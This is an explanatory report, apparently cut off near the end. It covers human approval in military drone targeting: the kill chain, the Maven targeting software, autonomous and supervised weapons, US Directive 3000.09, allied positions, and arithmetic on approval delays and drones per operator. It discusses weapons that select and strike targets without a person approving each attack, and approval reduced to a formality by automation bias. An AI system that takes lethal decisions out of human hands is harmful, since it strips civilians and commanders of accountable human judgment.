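# Human approval in military drone targeting, and why it persists as machines decide faster

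## How a drone strike is decided and where the human stands

A drone strike is an attack by an aircraft with nobody on board. Some drones fire a missile or drop a bomb and fly home, while others carry an explosive and destroy themselves when they hit. Either kind of strike is part of a longer process that armed forces call targeting, in which people and software look for possible targets, identify them, decide whether to attack, and afterwards check the result. Most armed forces say that a person makes the decision to attack.

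The work around that person now goes very quickly. In the first 24 hours of the US and Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, US forces used a software platform called Maven Smart System to help strike more than 1,000 targets. That is about ten times as many as they could strike before they had it, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS).

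Much of the decision is made before any drone takes off. *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (Tollast, Sylvia and Savill, 2026) distinguishes deliberate targeting, in which staff identify and locate a target days or weeks ahead, from dynamic targeting, which deals with targets that emerge during operations or in the 24 hours before them. For both, governments and senior commanders have already written down who may approve what, who may accept a risk to civilians, and which sites are off limits (the "no-strike list"). Ministers keep some decisions for themselves. The person who approves a strike therefore works within limits that other people set, sometimes much earlier.

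### One strike, step by step

US forces divide dynamic targeting into six steps, known together as the targeting cycle or kill chain: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The wording goes back to 1996, when General Ronald Fogleman, then the US Air Force's chief of staff, predicted that forces would soon be able to "find, fix or track, and target anything that moves". "Engage" and "assess" came later, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000) recounts.

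The US Department of Defense (2018) set out the inputs and outputs of each of the six steps in its joint targeting manual, and has since revised its targeting doctrine. Bloomberg, which saw internal documents, reported in June 2026 that AI is to have a bigger role in choosing targets; Life.ru's *Пентагон доверит ИИ выбор целей для ударов в будущих войнах* (2026) summarizes the report in Russian. The department seems to have kept the six steps, since Tollast and colleagues still described targeting in those terms in August.

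Take, as an invented example, a truck-mounted missile launcher that has just driven out of a shed.

Staff start the find step with the commander's priorities and a plan for where to point the sensors. When a satellite, drone camera or radar receiver detects something, it is at first only an "emerging target". Staff then decide whether to pursue it now, pass it to the slower deliberate process, keep looking, or discard it, possibly adding it to the no-strike list. Software does much of the searching. Maven's computer-vision models, which recognise objects in images, put a yellow box around each possible target in live satellite or drone video. There is too much imagery for staff to search by eye. The technology chief of the satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to go through one day of the company's pictures.

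Fixing the launcher means turning a detection into a positive identification, a location accurate enough for a weapon, and an estimate of how long the launcher will stay exposed. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who was Project Maven's first director, said that analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time getting the data together and 3 percent analysing it. Maven puts the feeds on one map, and the version that US Central Command ran in 2024 drew on 179 sources. Combining the feeds does not by itself establish what a detected object is. Tollast and colleagues point out that radio direction-finding gets less accurate at long range and that an enemy can transmit false signals, so unless the area is empty, targeting staff will also want to check the location with a camera or an imaging radar.

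A sensor then has to stay on the launcher until the strike is over. If the launcher drives under a bridge and the sensor loses it, staff return to the fix step, or even the find step. The track step produces an unbroken track and an updated estimate of the time left. Some drones can do the tracking on board. The Altius, from the American company Anduril, can recognise and track targets by itself, according to Just Security's July 2026 analysis *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

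The fourth step, confusingly called "target", includes the approval step, when a person with the authority authorises or refuses the strike. Before that decision, staff work from the identified launcher, the weapons within reach and all the restrictions. They confirm that an attack would serve the commander's aims and comply with the law of war. They also make sure no friendly forces are in the way, match a weapon to the target and estimate the harm to anyone nearby. The US Department of Defense noted that this can take a long time because there are so many requirements to satisfy.

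Software now does much of the pairing of weapons with targets. Maven ranks candidate weapons for a strike, and a user can compare them by time to strike, distance and fuel, pick one and order the strike from the same screen. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the most efficient targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war with roughly 20 people instead of more than 2,000. Exercises cannot show how 20 people would judge real targets with civilians nearby.

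After approval, the order goes to the crew, who must receive and understand it. The unit keeps checking the target's identity during the engagement, because a bus may pull up beside the launcher. Software on the drone may steer it over the last stretch, which is known as terminal guidance. After the strike, staff confirm the impact, make a first estimate of the damage and, if the weapon clearly missed, may get permission to attack again. Maven's users watch the effects on the same feeds they used to find the target.

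The manual noted in 2018 that a single aircraft with both sensors and weapons might carry out the first five steps and the assessment, with a much shorter approval process. Such an aircraft is an ordinary armed drone if a crew controls it, and an autonomous weapon if software does the crew's part.

### The main kinds of drone

The best-known armed drones of the 2000s and 2010s were remotely piloted aircraft such as the American MQ-9 Reaper. These are the size of a small plane and return to base after a mission. A crew, sometimes on another continent, flies the aircraft by satellite link, watches through its cameras and fires its missiles.

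FPV (first-person-view) drones are far smaller and cheaper, and often have explosives strapped to the frame. The pilot steers using the drone's camera. Swarajya, an Indian magazine, observed that in almost all the footage from Ukraine of these drones hitting moving vehicles, a person guided the drone all the way in. This requires a line-of-sight radio link, which the enemy can jam.

A loitering munition is something between a drone and a missile, according to the Center for the Study of the Drone's *Loitering Munitions* (2017). It circles an area, waits for a target and destroys itself in the attack. Bode and Watts (2023) found that current models for use against people have flight times of 15 minutes to six hours and ranges of five to 50 kilometres. Operators may launch one before they know exactly what it will hit.

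In a swarm, several drones coordinate under one operator. Bloomberg's Katrina Manson described a demonstration on a Maryland farm in August 2026, in an article that InternetUA's *Bloomberg* (2026) presents in Ukrainian. The company Auterion flew five quadcopters, carrying chalk instead of explosives, against an old British tank. The operator zoomed in on the lead drone's picture, marked five patches of pixels on the tank, flipped up a red cover and pressed one button. The drones then flew the last 200 metres by themselves, each locked onto its own patch, and would have followed the tank if it had moved.

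### In, on and out of the loop

People usually describe the human role by its position relative to a "loop" of decisions. With a human in the loop, the system cannot attack a target until a person approves that attack. The Maryland swarm had a human in the loop because a person picked the tank and pressed the button, although the drones flew the last stretch alone.

With a human on the loop, the system attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. A Swedish test in January 2026 worked this way. A small BAE Systems drone called ALMA, running software from the company Scaleout, flew over a snowy range and detected several objects. It ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable, flew to it and dropped an explosive. A pilot stood by on a live link but never stepped in, according to InternetUA's *Без втручання людей* (2026). People still set the mission and started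 it, and the drone relied on a map that a human had drawn, according to Amir's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (2026).

With a human out of the loop, the system selects and attacks targets after activation, and no one can intervene. Such systems predate the current wave of AI. Israel's Harpy, a loitering munition from the early 1990s, searches for enemy radars and attacks the ones it detects. Russia's V2U, which appeared in February 2025, can reportedly use AI to select and attack targets without a radio link, though that account rests on Ukrainian intelligence.

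US policy has its own categories, which turn on whether an operator selected the target.

These labels mostly describe how someone is using a drone, not the drone itself. The Harop, a later development of the Harpy, can run fully autonomously or with a human in the loop, according to DIMSE, a database of Israeli arms exports. An operator switches between the two modes by changing a setting on the same aircraft. Anduril has marketed the Altius as having an operator "on the loop", but the company's chief executive explained in 2023 that the operator still makes the final call on whether to engage, which, as Just Security points out, puts the human back in the loop. A lost signal can also change the human's role. If the Swedish drone had lost its link halfway and carried on, the standby pilot could not have stopped it and would have gone from on the loop to out of it without anyone changing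 the software.

It can be hard to establish after a strike whether a human controlled the weapon. The Turkish company STM advertised its Kargu-2 loitering munition as having "both autonomous and manual modes". In 2021 a UN panel of experts appeared to conclude that forces on the Libyan government's side had used it in 2020 to attack militias without human supervision. STM replied that the operator performs the whole mission. Bode and Watts note that much of the public information on such weapons comes from their manufacturers, who have a commercial interest in them, and the wreckage will not necessarily show which mode was on.

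Even the line between a human on the loop and one out of the loop is partly a matter of degree. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry, uses the example of a sentry gun that shoots at anything moving within a set area. A commander can switch it off, but the gun reacts much faster than the commander, so the off switch may provide little supervision.

### Weapons that select targets and software that recommends them

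Maven is a decision-support system that proposes, ranks and describes targets but does not fire weapons. A person chooses a target and gives the order. An autonomous weapon system selects and attacks targets itself. Human approval can be missing with either kind of system.

A weapon that can strike without anyone approving the target removes the human decision. A decision-support system keeps the approval step on the screen, but approval can become a formality if the person accepts whatever the software proposes (automation bias) or has too many proposals to examine properly. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reported such concerns from a hearing in Washington on 16 September.

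Human approval can also be lost when systems are connected. Tollast and colleagues describe a possible chain in which a satellite detects something, a drone goes to investigate, and the drone sends the coordinates straight to an artillery unit. The process could take seconds and, as they describe it, would involve no human. The satellite, the drone and the gun might each seem unremarkable to someone looking for autonomous weapons, so a rule applied to one weapon at a time could miss the lack of human approval.

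### Why speed matters, and the puzzle it leaves

Arguments for speeding up this process usually go back to John Boyd, a US Air Force fighter pilot who became a military theorist. Boyd described fighting as a loop of four activities: observe, orient, decide, act (OODA). Observing means taking in information, and orienting means interpreting it in light of experience and expectation. Once a side decides and acts, its action changes the situation and the loop starts again. Both sides do this at the same time, so if one is faster, the other keeps responding to a situation that has already passed and grows more confused. Boyd's idea is often summarized as "the faster side wins", though some critics dispute that claim.

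The targeting cycle fits Boyd's scheme fairly well. Finding, fixing and tracking a target correspond to observing and orienting, approval is the decision, engagement is the act, and assessment informs the next round. Armed forces now speak of "decision advantage", which Tollast and colleagues define as making more and better decisions than the enemy, at a faster rate. This definition includes the quality of decisions as well as their speed, but Tollast and colleagues also find that the focus on speed is a common factor in many of the problems they see in modern targeting.

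In a video on 11 March 2026, eleven days into the Iran war, Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, said AI tools help leaders decide "faster than the enemy can react". The tools can cut processes from hours or days to seconds, Cooper said. In the same passage, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*, Cooper promised that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". In April, Cooper told a Pentagon briefing that humans are "always in the loop", according to The Morung Express' *US highlights AI use in Iran operations*.

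Those statements come from an official and go further than US policy, which asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment" but not for human approval of each attack. Why, then, does a commander who values speed say that a person stays in the decision, if that person slows it down?

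## What the rules require of the human

No general US rule requires a person to approve each drone strike. The closest is Directive 3000.09, a Pentagon policy on autonomy in weapons first issued in November 2012. The latest public version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect on 25 January. It applies mainly to the people who design, test, buy and field weapons. Its one general provision for the officer who approves a particular strike is that anyone who authorises, directs or operates a weapon it covers must take appropriate care and follow the law of war, treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement. What the officer may approve depends mostly on those other rules and on the limits that ministers and commanders set in advance.

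The 2023 reissue changed little. An unnamed official called it "a clarification, not a major change", according to DoD ManTech, a Pentagon website. The 2012 definition of an autonomous weapon referred to a "human operator", as the Federation of American Scientists quoted it at the time. The 2023 text uses only "operator", but the glossary defines an operator as a person, so dropping "human" doesn't change the meaning.

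### Who selects the target

The directive's categories depend on who selects the target. Once activated, an autonomous weapon system can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The category expressly includes weapons that an operator watches and can stop, so a weapon with a human on the loop is still autonomous under US policy. A semi-autonomous weapon system is intended to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected.

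Software in a semi-autonomous weapon may detect, track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, prioritize the selected ones, time the shot and guide the weapon to its target. The operator only has to choose which targets to attack.

A "specific target group" is a discrete set, such as one formation of tanks or one flight of aircraft. A general class or type of target, such as a particular model of tank, does not count. An operator has therefore selected the targets when sending a drone after the four tanks on a ridge, but not when sending it after any T-72 it can find.

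The rules are harder to apply once the targets move. In a hypothetical case from Just Security, a brigade launches a swarm at a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered to find cover by the time the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the drones may search for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, or whether the operator's selection lapsed when the formation broke up. The directive offers a partial answer in its rule for "fire and forget" missiles, whose seekers lock onto something only after launch. These missiles count as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics maximise the chance that only selected targets are in the seeker's view when it switches on. A swarm that searches a wide area for several minutes would be hard to fit within that rule.

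### Judgment without approval

Both kinds of weapon must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate". According to Just Security, the US mission to the United Nations said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level of judgment depends on the weapon's surroundings.

Under the more concrete requirements, a weapon must complete its engagement within the time and area that the commander and operator intended, or else break off or get more input from the operator. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls, see the state of the system and know how to switch its functions on and off. All of these requirements can be met without an operator ever approving an individual target.

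Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive, works through several cases in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) to show what counts as judgment. In one, a commander has authorised the use of force and an operator launches an air-to-air missile where radio links do not work, so nobody can call it back. The missile turns on its seeker, finds a target with image-recognition software and destroys it. Horowitz counts two human judgments here, the commander's and the operator's. In a harder case, uncrewed aircraft ordered to attack enemy bombers in a war zone launch missiles at the ones they identify. Horowitz then relies on the judgment of the commander who authorised the mission.

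Commanders can exercise judgment in this sense well before the strike, about a mission and a class of target, without anyone having looked at what the weapon hits. Horowitz defends this on grounds of accountability, since some identifiable person always authorised the force and answers for it. That is reasonable, but in the case of the scattered tanks, a commander can be accountable for launching the swarm without having made any judgment about the particular vehicle it destroyed.

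Horowitz thinks the right amount of autonomy depends on the weapon. An autonomous tank would probably need much more oversight, because it could encounter many circumstances and targets. It is also easier to show that software can recognise ships and planes than to show that it can tell whether a person is a combatant.

### Reviews, exemptions and tests

Most new autonomous weapons need senior approval twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary of defense for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who is the second-highest-ranking US officer, must approve both times. The under secretary for research and engineering must also approve development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment must also approve fielding.

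At the first review, the officials verify that the design leaves room for human judgment, accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and comes with adequate plans for testing. Lawyers must have completed a preliminary review by then. At the officials' second review, they require completed tests under realistic conditions, trained operators, a finished legal review, and a demonstration that engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour.

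Developers need a new approval at both stages if an approved system's algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures become substantially different. The directive sets no threshold for "substantially", which could matter a lot for a drone whose software changes often. Research, prototyping and experiments need no senior approval, as Horowitz stresses. However, a prototype that troops use in real operations counts as fielded.

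Paragraph 1.2.d exempts four kinds of weapon from the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode intended for autonomous use
- operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend staffed bases or crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft against urgent or massed attacks, and that engage only materiel (equipment, not people)
- operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again only against materiel
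- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, such as some forms of electronic attack

These weapons are exempt from the senior review, but they must still be tested. Testers must put both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons through realistic trials against an enemy who adapts. They must look for unexpected behaviour, check the software for cyber weaknesses, and confirm after later changes that the safety features still work. Under the directive, the aim is to reduce unintended engagements to an acceptable level, which does not mean the weapon must never engage anything.

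The effect of these duties depends on the staff available to carry them out. Liang (2026) reported in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the Pentagon's budget request would cut its operational testing office by two-thirds.

In cases of urgent military need, any of the four officials involved in the senior reviews may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive them. The provision is one sentence long, sets no time limit and does not define "urgent". As worded, it lifts only the review requirements, so the testing duties and the human-judgment standard still apply.

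### Four weapons in the flowchart

A flowchart in the directive shows which weapons need senior review. A weapon goes through the ordinary buying process if an earlier approval covers it, if it is only for semi-autonomous use, or if another exemption applies. Otherwise, it goes to senior review. Assuming that none has an earlier approval, four drone-related weapons would be handled as follows.

| Weapon | Who selects the target | US category | Senior review |
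|---|---|---|---|
| Remotely piloted aircraft | The crew | Semi-autonomous at most | No |
| FPV drone that homes on a target its operator locked | The operator | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Loitering munition that hunts any tank of a given type | The munition | Autonomous | Yes, before development and before fielding |
| Supervised gun that defends a staffed base against drones | The gun, while an operator watches | Operator-supervised autonomous | No |

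The directive is easy to apply to remotely piloted aircraft. A missile that the crew guides with a laser falls outside the directive, which excludes munitions that an operator guides manually. The same exclusion seems to cover an FPV drone that a pilot steers all the way into its target.

Adding terminal guidance brings the FPV drone under the directive, but only as a semi-autonomous weapon, because the definition allows such weapons to home in on a selected target. The drone would change category if developers intended its software to abandon the locked vehicle and choose another. Ukraine, which the directive does not bind, used drones that came close to changing category in this way in June 2025, during Operation Spiderweb, a quadcopter attack on airfields deep inside Russia. According to Just Security, operators chose the target groups on their screens, but the drones could continue after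 losing the signal and use their own software to identify and prioritise targets.

The tank-hunting munition meets none of the exemptions because it selects its own targets, is used to attack rather than defend, and is lethal. The directive still allows US forces to have it if the officials sign off twice. Horowitz told reporters at the 2023 reissue that the policy "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023). The munition would need review even if it were ordered to attack only one chosen formation, as long as its developers also intended it to have an autonomous mode.

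The gun fires without anyone approving each shot, yet it needs no senior review. It is exempt only because the base has people in it, the gun engages equipment, and the operator can stop it. If a commander wanted to use the same gun on infantry, the exemption would no longer apply and the commander would need specific approval first. Weapons of this kind may soon reach bases faster. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued guidance in November 2026 on the Pentagon's slow process for buying and fielding counter-drone weapons.

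### How a misreading became a rule

Directive 3000.09 does not contain the words "human in the loop", and Horowitz says the drafters left them out on purpose. Officials still cite the directive as the source of such a rule. In June 2026, NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quoted a Defense Department official as saying that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop" when US forces use autonomous functions.

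The official who spoke to NOTUS attributed to the directive a requirement it does not contain. Admiral Cooper's promise that humans will always make the final decision in the Iran war concerns what US forces do, and could be true even though no rule requires it.

Horowitz thinks people confuse two loops when they talk about a "human in the loop". The operational loop always includes a human, because a commander authorises force and sends units to use it. In the tactical loop, somebody decides about each target, but some existing weapons operate without a human in that role. Horowitz would drop the phrase and talk about human responsibility.

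Many people inside the Pentagon believed that autonomous weapons were prohibited, according to Horowitz, who describes the resulting barriers as imaginary at first "and then real". This could happen if a programme office thought human approval of every strike was compulsory and so never proposed a weapon that worked without it. Senior officials would then have no such weapons to review, and the absence of approved ones would look like proof of a ban.

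The actual rules also give developers a reason to keep human approval, because leaving the final choice to an operator avoids two rounds of senior review. Horowitz calls those reviews a simple checklist that any sound weapon should pass, but a busy programme office might still prefer not to need them.

How many weapons this has held back is unknown. Horowitz names no cancelled project, and because he worked on the directive, he has some reason to blame its readers instead of its text. Operators of Anduril's Altius drone have a person make the final call, which fits his account, but technical limits or customers' caution would explain it equally well. Just Security found no reports of US forces deploying an offensive, fully autonomous weapon, though the Pentagon has not directly said that it has no such weapons.

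The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a statement of US nuclear policy, committed the country to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The 2023 directive has no such requirement, and the Pentagon's earlier commitment makes that omission harder to attribute to careless drafting.

### The update that has not appeared

On 5 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and annual reviews after that. The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI and fewer "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". It also calls for systems that people can control, meaning that people can monitor what a system does and take corrective action. It does not require a person to approve each attack.

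Nguyen and Horowitz assessed the memorandum in separate essays in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Horowitz found more continuity with the previous administration's policy than change, and thought updating the directive made sense, depending on what the update contained.

The 90 days ended on 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new directive by early December. On 2 December, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) described the timetable for a new headquarters for the military's drone efforts without mentioning a revised directive. This is weak evidence, since the timetable concerns a different reform. The Pentagon may also have updated the directive without publishing it.

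Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, objected within a week of the order, writing to Hegseth on 12 June that weaker safeguards and hurried reviews could lead to attacks on friendly troops and civilians (Gallego, 2026). The United States might lose its bases or overflight rights in an allied country after one such accident. An enemy who knew this would have a motive to cause an accident by tampering with a system the Pentagon had fielded in haste. Gallego asked whether the Pentagon had assessed that danger, whether it briefed allies about autonomous weapons on their territory, and what staff it had for preventing civilian harm. He requested answers by 26 June and had received none when NOTUS published its article.

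This argument for care has little to do with moral objections to machines that kill. Gallego also raised a moral objection, telling NOTUS that taking humans out of the decision makes it easier to kill and therefore easier to go to war.

### Targeting software and the revised doctrine

The Pentagon has meanwhile revised its targeting doctrine, which sets out how staff plan and carry out strikes. This doctrine is separate from the directive, which regulates weapons. Amoussou (2026), in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*, dates the new version to April 2026 and cites Bloomberg's report that it gives AI a bigger role in choosing targets.

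SoftwareSeni's *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?*, an article on a software company's blog, makes a much stronger claim. It says a commander would watch strikes that AI initiates and could veto them, sometimes with only seconds to do so, instead of approving each engagement in advance. That would put the human on the loop, and Cooper's promise would no longer match the doctrine. But the Pentagon has not released the text, and a company blog's reading of a news report is weak evidence for so large a change. There is better evidence for the more modest claim that AI gets a bigger part in choosing targets.

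Directive 3000.09 would not necessarily cover such a change. It excludes systems that are not weapon systems, so its plain wording leaves out Maven, which recommends targets but does not fire. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the update should extend the definition to any software that can select and engage targets without an operator, whether the software is in a munition or commands one. This is consistent with the directive, whose definition depends on what a system does. The extended definition would cover a satellite, a drone and a gun that software had linked into one automatic chain, but not Maven, as long as a person actually chooses the target and orders the strike.

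The House Armed Services Committee's version of the fiscal 2027 defence bill would require guidelines for AI that helps with planning, developing targets, choosing weapons or recommending an attack, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The bill leaves most of the guidelines' content to the Pentagon.

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished a more detailed draft on 10 June. It would put the human-judgment standard and the existing reviews into law, so that the Pentagon could not drop them by rewriting its own directive. According to Liang, the draft would also require that operators be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control. The system would have to record the data and logic behind its target selection, and the Pentagon would have to log failures and near misses. The draft would forbid using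 AI or autonomy in any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

Taken literally, the requirement for a way to stop the weapon is stricter than the directive. The air-to-air missile in Horowitz's example, which nobody can override after launch, might not meet it. Yet the draft does not require a person to approve each strike, and the committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous technology. Horowitz told NOTUS that a law on the central role of human decisions in the use of force would be a good way for Congress to make a difference.

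The Senate bill had not reached the floor when NOTUS reported on it in June, and Liang wrote in the summer that it was uncertain whether the full Congress would pass its clauses. They are not binding until both chambers pass them and they become law.

### What other governments have written

The Cove, an Australian Army website, compares the wording several allies use. British military rules from November 2024 require "appropriate human oversight". The broader British policy, *Ambitious, safe, responsible*, refers to "meaningful human control", achieved through human involvement that suits the context. The United States has consistently opposed that phrase because, as Horowitz explains, it implies closer supervision than many existing guided weapons receive. The British policy may not differ much from the American one in practice, though, because the human involvement it requires depends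 on the context.

NATO's principles call for clear human responsibility and "appropriate levels of judgment and care", a flexible phrase that also appears in the Pentagon's 2020 AI principles. In September 2025, 42 states backed "meaningful human control" in a joint statement at UN talks, but that term has no agreed definition, so it does not settle whether a person must approve each attack.

The positions China and Russia have taken at the UN talks do not commit either country to keeping a human in the loop. In a 2022 paper for the talks, China described as unacceptable those autonomous weapons that are lethal, run without human control from start to finish and cannot be stopped, among other features. It considered highly autonomous weapons acceptable if they stayed under human control, so a weapon with an off switch could arguably qualify. Russia has said that human control matters but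 that each state should decide what form it takes.

The terms may not mean the same thing in each language. American and Chinese experts have been compiling parallel definitions, which appear in Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), but they do not speak for either government.

American officers often assume the worst about their rivals' intentions. Retired Lieutenant General Ross Coffman, formerly deputy head of US Army Futures Command, told Schogol that China, Russia, North Korea and Iran aim to replace humans with AI, and gave the example of a weapon that fires automatically when it detects movement. Russia's V2U drone fits that account if Ukrainian intelligence describes it correctly, but it is only one weapon. Coffman's claim about all four governments goes well beyond any policy China or Russia has stated.

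## How much time human approval costs

Suppose a targeting cycle takes 60 minutes, five of which are spent on human approval. Removing approval would shorten the cycle to 55 minutes, making it only 1.09 times as fast. Now suppose software cuts the other 55 minutes to five. The cycle then takes ten minutes, and removing approval would make it twice as fast, even though approval takes no longer than before.

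These numbers are invented, because published trials rarely time approval by itself. They still show that how much approval slows the process depends heavily on how long the other steps take. Similar calculations work for how many targets a force can approve in a day and how many drones one operator can run.

### The delay to one strike

The general rule is Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that the part of a job that cannot go faster limits the speed of the whole. Let p be approval's share of the original cycle, and suppose software makes everything else s times as fast. The whole cycle then speeds up by a factor of

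1 / (p + (1 − p) / s)

In the example, p is 1/12 and s is 11, so the cycle becomes six times as fast. Even if the software did its part instantly, the cycle would be only 1/p, or 12, times as fast, because the person's five minutes would remain.

If human approval takes *a* minutes and the rest of the targeting cycle takes *r* minutes, removing approval makes the cycle 1 + *a*/*r* times as fast. With a five-minute approval, that factor is 1.09 when the rest takes 55 minutes, 2 when it takes five minutes, and 11 when it takes 30 seconds. Software that shortens the rest of the cycle therefore increases the pressure on the person who approves.

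Ratios can make the delay from approval look larger than it is, since removing approval saves the same five minutes whether the cycle takes an hour or ten minutes. Those five minutes would seldom matter against a bridge, but they can matter against a target that moves. Say a missile launcher will drive back into its shed eight minutes after a drone first sees it. A 60-minute cycle misses the launcher with or without approval. A ten-minute cycle also misses it, but removing approval shortens that cycle to five minutes, which is fast enough to hit the launcher.

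Amdahl's law also assumes that the steps come one after another, but an officer may be able to review a target while the drone is flying there. If the flight takes six minutes and the crew can still call off the attack, a five-minute review adds no delay. Commanders can therefore save time by starting the review earlier, unless the drone finds its target only after it arrives.

For many air strikes, approval is a tiny part of the wait before a strike. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) describes the 72-hour cycle that US forces use to plan each day's air missions, from the commander's guidance to the start of the missions. Staff spend the first 12 hours on objectives and the next 24 on developing and ranking targets. Matching weapons and aircraft to the targets takes 30 hours, some of which overlap with the target work. Writing the order takes another six hours, and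 staff issue it 12 hours before the missions begin.

A five-minute approval would take up about 0.1 percent of those 72 hours. Software that wrote the whole order instantly would shorten the cycle to 66 hours, making it about 9 percent faster. The timetable dates from the Vietnam War, and according to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco it repeatedly frustrated General Tommy Franks, the American commander in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. They think that AI could shorten it considerably and that the main obstacle is access to data, much of which is kept in individual units' spreadsheets and slides.

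US forces can strike faster than this through dynamic targeting, but they keep only a small number of aircraft on alert for it. If dozens of targets suddenly become urgent, the alert aircraft can't strike them all, and it is too late to rewrite the next day's order. A force in that position would gain much more from faster planning than from dropping human approval.

### A thousand targets in a day

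US forces struck 1,000 targets in 24 hours at the start of the Iran war, or one every 86 seconds on average. If a single officer had to approve every target as it came up, the officer would have that long for each and would have to work the full 24 hours without sleep.

If a proper review takes 30 minutes, reviewing 1,000 targets a day takes 500 hours of work. That requires about 21 reviewers working at any moment, or 63 people in eight-hour shifts. If each review took five minutes, four people at a time would be enough. In general, the number of reviewers needed at any moment equals the number of targets per hour multiplied by the hours each review takes.

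Twenty-one reviewers are enough only if the targets arrive evenly. If half the targets come in the first six hours, the reviewers can deal with 252 in that time, leaving 248 in the queue. A target that arrives at the end of the six hours then waits almost six more for review. To avoid a queue, the force would need 42 reviewers for those hours, but only 14 for the rest of the day. Staff could also review fixed targets before the fighting starts, which would spread the work over weeks.

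Sixty-three reviewers are not many for a large headquarters. Adding them to the 20 or so people in the US Army's Maven exercises would make that team about four times as large, but still only about 4 percent of the size of its 2003 counterpart. The comparison is rough, since nobody has shown that the 20 could handle 1,000 targets a day. But if software frees so many people from targeting work, the force could probably assign some of them as reviewers.

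When there are too many targets to review, adding staff can therefore be an alternative to removing human approval. Extra staff help much less when a target is about to move, because each review still takes 30 minutes no matter how many run at once. Several people could split one review, with one checking the target's identity while another checks the surrounding buildings. That would shorten the wait somewhat, but someone would still have to combine their findings and decide.

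A force may find it harder to add people with the authority to approve strikes than to add staff. If a minister must approve every strike near a hospital, the force cannot appoint 21 ministers to share the work. It would have to delegate the decision to more junior people or let the minister's queue grow. Delegation keeps a human in the loop, but 21 officers may not all apply the same standard.

### How many drones one person can run

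A person who supervises several drones has to divide attention among them. Robotics researchers use the term "fan-out" for the number of robots that one person can run at an acceptable standard. A common formula for it is

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a drone can work well without attention, and interaction time is how long the operator needs to deal with it. If a drone can fly alone for 90 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of the operator's time, the operator can attend to three others for 30 seconds each before returning to it. The fan-out, or the number of drones one operator can handle, is therefore four.

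Operators also lose time between interactions, such as when a video feed loads or when they work out what a drone has been doing. If each interaction involves 30 seconds of waiting, it takes 60 seconds in total, and the fan-out falls to 90/60 + 1, or 2.5. In practice, the operator can handle two drones, or three if one is often neglected.

The more carefully an operator checks each target, the fewer drones they can handle. If a drone searches alone for ten minutes before it finds something to attack, an operator who takes 30 seconds to approve each target can handle 21 drones, while one who takes five minutes can handle three. A commander can therefore assign more drones to each operator by allowing less time for each decision, without changing any rule about human approval.

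The formula also assumes that the drones take turns. If four drones find targets at the same moment and each approval takes 30 seconds, the last drone gets its answer after two minutes. The operator in the Maryland demonstration avoided such a queue by marking five aim points on one tank and sending all five drones with one button. This works when the targets are close together and the operator can see them all, but it is less useful when a swarm spreads out over a town.

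*Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) concludes that one person can. The evidence comes from OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. At its final exercise, in November 2021, two commanders mostly took turns running a swarm of small drones and ground robots in a mock town at Fort Campbell. On the main days the swarm had 81 to 93 real vehicles, plus 30 to 125 simulated ones.

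The commander saw a model of the town through a virtual-reality headset and ordered tasks such as surveying a particular building. Software could choose suitable vehicles, and the vehicles planned their own routes. A whole mission could start from a plan the team had prepared in advance. In an account from Oregon State University, Adams compared the commander to an American football quarterback, who selects a play and makes small adjustments to it. In terms of the formula, the vehicles had a long neglect time, and one interaction covered many of them.

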